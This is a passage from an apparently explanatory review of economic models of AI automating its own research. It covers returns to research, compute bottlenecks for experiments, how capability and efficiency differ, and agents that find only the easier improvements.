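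The 15% threshold depends on the returns to research, and a different estimate of progress changes it a great deal. With a fourfold gain over 16 points, the conclusion reverses once returns exceed about 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, that algorithmic improvements of all kinds reduce the compute needed tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported fourfold gain is enough to pass. Since a plausible value for returns could reverse the conclusion, a modeller should show a range.

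How fast research effort is growing is also uncertain. OpenAI's report of a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute used for internal coding suggests that effort is now growing much faster than the threefold rise assumed in the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues kept the lower figure because they don't know how much developers spend on each input, and because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. If effort is growing faster but efficiency isn't, returns are lower than 1.

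### What AI companies report

The other reports that AI companies published in 2026 show AI contributing more to research, but they don't measure the middle term of the condition. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, since an engineer with an AI assistant can easily write more code than a task needs. Even an eightfold increase in research productivity over the 16 points would fall short of the twelvefold increase that the calibration requires.

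Favaro and Clark also compared the research decisions of AI and human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This comparison is closer to what a takeoff model needs, because deciding what to try next may be harder to automate than writing code. But it doesn't measure how much faster research goes when the AI decides.

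METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found smaller effects in a survey of technical workers. In early 2026, the workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. These figures are also self-reported, and the workers may have had less capable models than Anthropic's staff.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using spending to estimate the middle term. If a developer divides its research budget efficiently, the fraction it spends on running AI researchers equals the percentage by which research effort rises when it runs 1% more of them. Older estimates imply that one more index point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the spending fraction gives the middle term. A developer would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold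 at the top of that range, and would fall just short at the bottom even if it spent the whole budget. The spending fraction is not public, and the 15% to 30% range combines separate studies of different tasks and older models. Still, it would be useful for developers to publish the fraction, which requires no judgement about anyone's productivity.

All these calculations use returns estimated from human research, and they assume that returns to AI effort diminish no faster than returns to human effort. METR tested something close to this with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. If AI research in general works this way, the historical figures overstate the returns to AI effort. But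 one optimisation task is weak evidence for that, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer.

### Estimates from the history of software

Researchers estimated returns from fields with longer records before they tried to measure how AI affects its own development. Erdil and colleagues collected several of these estimates. They had detailed data on both efficiency and effort for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. For the other fields, they had little more than an average rate of improvement over four to twenty-one years, so they combined that rate with a broad initial guess about the exponents.

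| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of returns | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests run per day | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

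(The chess range is calculated from a standard error of 0.15. Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and linear programming is a standard method of optimisation.)

The central estimate is above 1 in four of the five fields, all except chess, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, but its estimate measures something different because it counts effort in automated tests, which are closer to experiment compute than to the number of researchers.

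The chess data also show that dividing one growth rate by another can give a misleading estimate of returns. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. The method works only when both quantities have been growing steadily for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues use it to get their returns of 1. They defend it by pointing to the smooth historical progress of algorithms, but don't expect it to hold once AI changes the pace of research.

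When efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, a modeller can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but not the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues found this in data on productivity in the whole US economy, where the two series were so closely correlated that 67 years of observations carried about as much information on each exponent as three independent ones. They couldn't even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Few people would accept that conclusion, but rejecting it requires other evidence. Even with excellent data on the returns, a takeoff modeller could therefore be unable to choose between the first two rows of the doubling-time table.

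### From history to a forecast

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the estimate for computer vision, since chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming mostly don't use the kind of AI that matters here. They then raise it because improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, might double the returns, and abilities that efficiency measures don't capture might double them again. Their best guess for the returns is about 1 to 4. The middle of that range depends on the upward adjustments, which are largely judgement.

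Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when AI can do as much additional research as it could with twice as many copies. Their estimate of 1 to 4 therefore already includes the steps from efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort. It corresponds to the entire left side of the condition, which came to 0.56 for recent AI, so it would be a mistake to use it as the returns to research in the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because the 0.56 applies to people working with AI and the 1 to 4 applies to AI that has replaced them.

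Eth and Davidson note that their estimate may be too high because it credits researchers with progress that came from growing computing power. Davidson and Houlden adjust for this and for AI researchers becoming smarter. They estimate a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%.

That 60% follows almost directly from the endpoints of the range. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1. Lowering both endpoints by a quarter, to 0.3 and 2.7, would put only 45% above 1. Nobody has data that could distinguish between those two ranges, so the 60% is best treated as a summary of informed guesses, much as Davidson and Houlden treat it.

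Davidson and Houlden's model also avoids the infinities in the doubling-time table. They assume a ceiling on how good software can get with fixed hardware, and they lower the returns by the same amount with each doubling until the returns reach 0 at the ceiling. Returns that begin at 1.2 fall to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that fully automates AI research, so returns would reach 1 and acceleration would end after software had improved between 10 times and about 460 times. Progress would still be fast then.

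The other main input is the initial speed of software progress, which they assume jumps to between 2 and 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a median of 8, as soon as automation is complete. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". The forecasts leave out any new chips that AI revenue might pay for.

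### The delay before an improvement helps

In the Jones equation, every improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a developer often has to train and test a new model first. Burtsev (2026) adds this delay in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He divides how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity by how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. This ratio, which he calls a reproduction number by analogy with epidemics, must exceed 1 for improvements to amplify themselves. When effort rises in proportion to efficiency in the Jones equation, the ratio is λ/β, the returns to research.

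Because of this delay, the effect of a small improvement cannot multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a developer does. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes almost two years to double. With the same returns, the Jones equation gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 times the length of the first. Faster growth requires shorter cycles, though some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, can skip retraining. A modeller who uses the Jones equation for a takeoff lasting only months should check that its doublings don't become shorter than the time needed to put a new model to work.

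Burtsev also shows why rapid progress is weak evidence of high returns. In his basic model, spending more on research makes capability grow faster without changing the reproduction number. Conversely, the amplification can be too slow to notice just after that number passes 1. Test scores can therefore rise steeply whether the reproduction number is above or below 1.

Measuring how much each new model adds to research productivity would provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of this. Whenever a developer finishes a model, it could give some research teams access a few weeks before the others and compare the teams' progress.

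## Adding compute for experiments and training

If labour is the only research input in a takeoff model, a thousand times as many AI researchers produce a thousand times as much research effort, even if the number of chips for testing their ideas stays the same. But researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each employee. Forethought concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with this 900-fold increase in thinking.

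A modeller can leave out experiment compute when studying a narrower question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experiment compute may strongly complement research labour, but omits it to study when AI labour can replace human labour. However, omitting it can reverse the answer to whether progress will accelerate.

### A thousandfold increase in labour

The usual way to add experiments is to combine them with labour in the same formula that Aghion and colleagues used for weak links. With *L* for research labour, *E* for experiment compute and σ for the elasticity of substitution between them, research effort is

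*R* = (½*E*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *R* = √(*E* × *L*). The result then goes into the Jones equation as research effort.

Suppose labour and experiment compute both start at 1, and labour then rises to 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so effort is 1/(½ + ½ × 0.001), or about 2. If σ is 1, effort is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If σ is 2, effort is (½ + ½√1,000)², or about 266.

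| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Most that labour alone can achieve | Returns to research needed for acceleration at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1,001 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit | 2 |
| 2 | 266 | No limit | 1.03 |

(The last column assumes that AI does all the research and that its labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency.)

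In every row, 1% more labour initially adds 0.5% to effort, so returns have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. As labour becomes plentiful, this percentage falls if labour and compute are complements and rises if they are substitutes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the long-run result that, if σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

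The rows for 0.7 and 0.9 show that complements can differ a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI based on an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI considered this low enough for a software-driven acceleration to die out. Forethought replies that thinking probably replaces compute more easily in AI research than economists have found for inputs in other fields, and sees a good chance that compute wouldn't slow an explosion until its late stages. This reply can hold with an elasticity below 1. At 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour still achieves half of what it would achieve at 1, and the ceiling is far away. A modeller therefore needs to know the elasticity's value, not only that it is below 1.

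The equal weights on labour and compute also affect the result. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that leading developers spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If σ is 1, labour's weight is then one-third, so a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort only tenfold. The returns to research must also be multiplied by one-third. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts the central estimates of these returns at 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, and the adjustment reduces them to between 0.4 and 0.6. The acceleration that looked likely when the model left out experiments then disappears, even though compute never imposes a hard ceiling at this elasticity.

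### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for its research. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more compute per employee, and the size of its response gives the elasticity. If a 1% change in relative prices changes compute per employee by 2%, σ is 2.

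Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58 when they used the raw amount of research compute, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the company's largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

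An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant while the price of compute halves, and a company responds by buying four times as much research compute per employee. The ratio of compute to labour has risen fourfold in response to a twofold change in price, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest models also became four times as big. A near-frontier experiment needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee even though their price doubled, so σ is 0.

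Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. The near-frontier version relies on a quantity that nobody outside the companies had observed. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how the number of staff changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

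Epoch AI's estimates cast more doubt on the one-third figure, since they imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training in 2024. Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI had distinguished "research" from "training" in its accounts, and much of the training category was probably experimental. Experiments could also account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

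A wrong ratio would bias the elasticity only if the factor by which it was wrong varied from year to year, and there is evidence that the ratio changes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training of its flagship model used less compute than before. That change came after the period Whitfill and Wu studied, and it is unknown whether the ratio was steadier then.

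The raw-compute estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1, when they priced compute differently. They also had data on only four companies, counted all staff rather than only researchers, and guessed some of the wages. It is better to run the model with several elasticities on both sides of 1 and show where the conclusion changes than to average 2.58 and −0.10.

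### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, and they may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of capability, doubling efficiency halves that compute. The number of AI researchers and the number of experiments then both double, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Experiments are no longer a bottleneck, and progress accelerates if returns exceed 1, as in the model without experiments.

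If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments the same chips can run, because they make the experiment and the biggest run more efficient by the same factor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

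An earlier analysis estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements responsible. They removed well-known ones from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the ones they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

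Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes with two designs: the transformer, which today's language models are based on, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more in large runs, gave another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimated that the whole gain over the period was perhaps 20-fold in very small runs.

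The 352 figure depends on a very long extrapolation, since the study's largest model had 29 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning could also shrink the gap. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out later reasoning models. But the finding that the advantage grows with scale doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Improvements that help mainly in large runs are hard to discover in small ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports his team's finding that, roughly, the algorithms that raise capabilities most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This favours counting near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute, and so favours the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

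### Compute for the final training run

Scale-dependent progress also affects what a new algorithm is worth once researchers have found it. Most takeoff models combine algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T* by multiplying them. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which an algorithm helps only if the developer has enough compute to use it:

*C* = *A* × *T*  or  *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

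The second formula multiplies compute by whichever is smaller, efficiency or compute.

| Efficiency, *A* | Compute, *T* | *A* × *T* | min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

When efficiency rises from 10 to 1,000 and compute stays at 10, capability rises 100-fold under the product formula and not at all under the minimum formula. Under the minimum formula, AI researchers could therefore keep making discoveries without making AI more capable, and the feedback loop would stop however high the returns to research were. Those discoveries would still be usable when more chips arrived. Moving from the second row to the third multiplies capability by 100 under the product formula and by 10,000 under the minimum formula, so a period of scarce chips could end with a very large jump in capability.

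The choice of formula also matters for capability concentration. Suppose two developers use the same algorithms, and one has compute of 10 and the other 100. If algorithmic efficiency rises from 10 to 100, the larger developer remains 10 times as capable under the product formula. Under the minimum formula, the two start out equally capable, and the larger developer becomes 10 times as capable. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude from their measurements that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

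The minimum formula is too strict to describe the past, since small runs became more efficient too. The product formula is too loose, and using it distorts the measurement of *A*. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as an old one in small runs and 100 times as efficient in large runs. A developer adopts it for small runs, discovers nothing else for several years, and buys enough chips to move to large runs. The developer's algorithms then appear to have improved tenfold when measured against the old method. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of ever larger models can have algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, and none when measured against ordinary transformers.

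Estimates of the returns to research would then be too high. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' findings as efficiency gains of 1.5-fold per year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research effort triples every year, as their calibration assumes, returns are about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier, rather than the 1 they used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few changes, and that most software progress may be due to better data rather than new algorithms.

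Some models assume that AI progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, and states that this rules out a software-only explosion. The model can be useful for asking what happens if compute growth slows, but citing it as evidence that better software alone can't sustain an acceleration would be circular.

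### Would research adapt to a fixed stock of chips?

All of this evidence comes from years when developers' compute grew every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. A company that knew its compute would stay fixed would have little reason to look for methods that need a hundred times more, and no way to test them. It might instead look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this change directed technical change.

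The argument weakens the inference from Gundlach and colleagues' data to a future with a fixed stock of chips, but it doesn't show that enough small-run improvements exist. A modeller could represent the argument by letting research effort affect efficiency at small and large scales separately. The modeller would then have to estimate two sets of returns, and the historical record provides little evidence of what small-run research could achieve if the leading companies put most of their effort into it.

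Another reply is that laboratories could design experiments that use less compute. With abundant labour, researchers can think longer about which experiments to run, and try ideas on small models first. Whitfill and Wu include this in their near-frontier version. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. If σ is 0.5, this raises the ceiling on effort in the first table from 2 to 2,000. A single improvement of this kind raises the ceiling, but AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones to remove it.

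Scale-dependent algorithms make it harder to predict frontier results from small runs, since an idea that looks modest or even harmful in a small run could be the one that matters at the frontier. Yet Gundlach and colleagues' own work gives the optimists some support. They detected the transformer's growing advantage with models that were tiny by current standards, by comparing several sizes and following the trend. However, they already knew which designs to compare, unlike a researcher choosing among thousands of untested ideas.

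Past data also don't cover the kind of labour that AI would supply. The companies that Whitfill and Wu studied could hire only humans, whereas AI systems might think 30 times as fast or be much better than any human at choosing experiments. Such systems might replace compute more easily than additional human staff did, but nobody has evidence on how much more easily.

### An experiment on the elasticity

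Ho and Whitfill argue that economists have learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. A developer could randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve its algorithms. This would avoid a weakness of the company data, in which compute, staff and model size all grew together. Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling experiments to measure how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. These would test whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

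An experiment that varies only compute can show how much compute helps today. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, to estimate the elasticity, the experiment should vary labour as well. They recognise that this would be expensive and offer two cheaper versions. One is to use AI labour instead of human labour, and the other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

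The managers' answers would probably be too imprecise to distinguish between values of σ. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. With ten times the labour, the increases are 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold, which a well-run experiment might distinguish. A company can't easily give a team ten times as many people, but it can give the team ten times as many AI agents. The experiment would also need groups with more compute and groups with more of both, since a small gain from labour alone could reflect a low weight on labour or duplicated work instead of a low elasticity.

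Even a clear result would apply only to the range tested, and the elasticity might differ once labour has grown a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill add that checking whether a new algorithm works at the frontier requires paying for a frontier-sized training run, so very few organisations could do the scaling experiments in full.

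## Separating what AI can do from how much of it can run

Whether or not a takeoff model includes experiments, the modeller has to decide how to measure AI research labour. The usual measure is a single number for the total work supplied by all AI researchers, so a hundred researchers count the same as one who is a hundred times as productive. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to this measure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under this measure, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That is hard to believe, because a student who would never have thought of Radford's ideas doesn't become more likely to think of them when ten thousand other students join the group. The allowance for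 duplicated effort in the Jones equation doesn't solve this problem, since it applies to the total amount of labour, regardless of who supplies it.

Better software can let the same chips run more copies of an AI system, or it can make each copy more capable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls it unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh the two, so it treats them as separate cases. A modeller who combines them in one number assumes that enough extra copies can always make up for a lack of capability.

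### Research as many tasks

Tadepalli instead treats AI research as a large number of tasks that complement each other. People can do all of the tasks, while AI can do only a share of them, which he calls capability. Efficiency is how much work each unit of inference compute produces on the tasks AI can do. Total AI labour, measured in units of one human researcher, is efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips that run AI researchers. Because the stock of chips is fixed, AI labour can grow only if efficiency does.

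The economist Benjamin Jones had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on any research field depends on what share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli adds the feedback loop, in which research progress raises both capability and efficiency.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks and there is no limit on AI labour. People leave those tasks to AI and concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work. If plentiful work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another, research output would double. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, which allows some compensation. With σ for the elasticity, the most that research can rise is

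(1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

At 0.61 the exponent is about 2.56, so research can rise at most about 6-fold (2^2.56) with half the tasks automated and about 366-fold (10^2.56) with 90% automated.

These limits assume unlimited AI labour. The table shows what happens with less, using the same formula for research output. (Research by people alone is 1.)

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human labour | 9 times human labour | 99 times human labour | Unlimited |
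|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 68 | 366 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 100 | about 134,000 |

In the top row, more AI labour soon stops helping because people can't keep up with their half of the tasks. In the second column of results, research rises no higher than 10 however capable AI becomes. That is the total supply of labour, with nine units from AI and one from people, and research can't exceed it. An AI system that learns to do more tasks without becoming cheaper to run only spreads the same amount of labour over more tasks.

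### Why the slower kind of progress decides

Both limits have to rise if research is to keep growing, and in the long run research grows only as fast as the lower one. Ideas also get harder to find. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the supply of AI labour, and it must also more than double the limit that human-only tasks impose. Tadepalli expresses these conditions as two kinds of returns:

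efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here λ and β are the exponents of the Jones equation, where *A* now stands for the general level of AI technology. When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Dividing by 1 − σ accounts for the exponent in the limit above. A software intelligence explosion happens if both returns exceed 1. If one is 3 and the other 0.9, progress eventually slows.

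If AI labour is plentiful but AI can do few tasks, fast capability progress can speed up research for a while, even if efficiency is improving too slowly to sustain the speed-up. AI labour becomes the constraint only later, which matters for short forecasts.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but an explosion is still possible if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. A model that starts from full automation, like Eth and Davidson's, can't be used to study that case.

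### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. This method has the weaknesses already described for other estimates of returns. He puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in AI companies' staff at about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

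The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the prices of downloadable models, which suggests that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. The other half goes to three estimates based on training. One of these puts efficiency growth at only 9% a year because it excludes gains that depend on scale. Using the price-based estimate alone would raise the returns to about 1.4. Keeping the average but counting experiment compute as part of research effort would lower them to 0.8. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses recent estimates in which software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. If inference efficiency improved that fast, the returns would be about 2.1. All of these choices are defensible, and they give returns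 both above and below 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates 60% of the work that only people could do before. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The median in his simulations is lower, at 2.01, largely because his ranges for two of the inputs lie mostly below his baseline values.

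The 60% is based on 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Research projects can take months, and they often lack the clearly defined goals and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. Fitting the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour would have lowered Tadepalli's capability returns from the baseline of 3.45 to about 1.4. If tasks also couldn't compensate for each other at all, the returns would have been about 0.5. Capability progress is therefore less certain to be fast enough than the baseline suggests.

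To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges he considered plausible. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability returns were high enough, and in 7%, only the efficiency returns were. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much of the research. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the sets.

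Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with only 24% for learning all five other inputs combined. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Developers know how much inference compute their own models need for a given task, so publishing how that amount has changed would reduce this uncertainty more than another estimate of the time horizon would.

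### What the task model leaves out

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The model omits experiment compute, so returns above 1 on both counts might not be enough for an explosion. It also omits training compute. The calibration removes growing compute's past contribution to the time horizon, but the model leaves open whether a developer with fixed training compute could keep building systems with longer horizons.

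The model also holds fixed the amount of compute used to run AI researchers. A developer could double that amount by taking chips away from customers, which would double AI labour just as doubling efficiency would. This would not change either kind of returns, so it would not affect whether progress accelerates in the long run, but it could greatly change a one-year forecast. If the chips came from experiments instead, research might slow down. To represent that choice, a model would need to include all three uses of compute and a rule for dividing chips between them.

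The question of whether many students can equal one Radford also arises within each task. Tadepalli counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency, so enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction can equal one brilliant choice. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption is least convincing for AI that chooses research directions better than any person, and he acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such AI.

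### Growth spurts

AI may also improve only some parts of an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. If the second becomes ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original compute, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if the second process needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double.

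The feedback loop weakens as this happens. At first, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. Progress could therefore meet the condition for acceleration at the start and fail it soon after. In that case, measurements from the early months would look much like the beginning of an explosion. If AI later learned to improve the first process as well, growth could pick up again.

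A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already work at 50% of the possible efficiency, their efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models cheaper to run, and less in designing new architectures. If most of AI's contributions are easy to check, a modeller should divide *A* into at least two parts. Keeping a single *A* with a constant elasticity would make a temporary spurt look like a permanent acceleration.

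### Agents that find only the easier improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents, systems that work on a task without supervision, pick quickly but reach only the lower apples, while people can reach all of them. If *a* is the share within the agents' reach, the share of apples left on the tree is

*a* × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *a*) × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

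where *x* is the money spent on humans (H) or agents (A), and *r* is how quickly that money finds apples. The table takes agents that can reach 30% of the apples and find those ten times as quickly as people do. (The numbers are invented.)

| Money spent | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3.4 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

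An agent that beats people on a small budget can therefore be useless as a replacement for them on a large one. Running it a second time doubles the spending but finds only 7% more. A sensible developer spends on agents first, then switches to people once people find more for the same money.

In this model, each new generation of AI gives a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. In a model with a single number for research labour, the extra labour keeps speeding up research for as long as it is there. The two patterns can be hard to tell apart from outside, because developers release new AI systems so often that a series of jumps may look smooth.

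In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the improvements that agents find then extend the reach of the next generation. Progress sustains itself if there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the current reach. Tadepalli notes that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant, so their condition for self-sustaining progress concerns only capability. Modelling whether enough agents can run requires adding efficiency.

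### Where people overtake the agents

The NanoGPT test mentioned earlier measured what METR (2026) calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement and above which people achieve more. In the apple table it is 3.4. People had already worked on NanoGPT for almost two years when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to train it faster. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI judge that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement.

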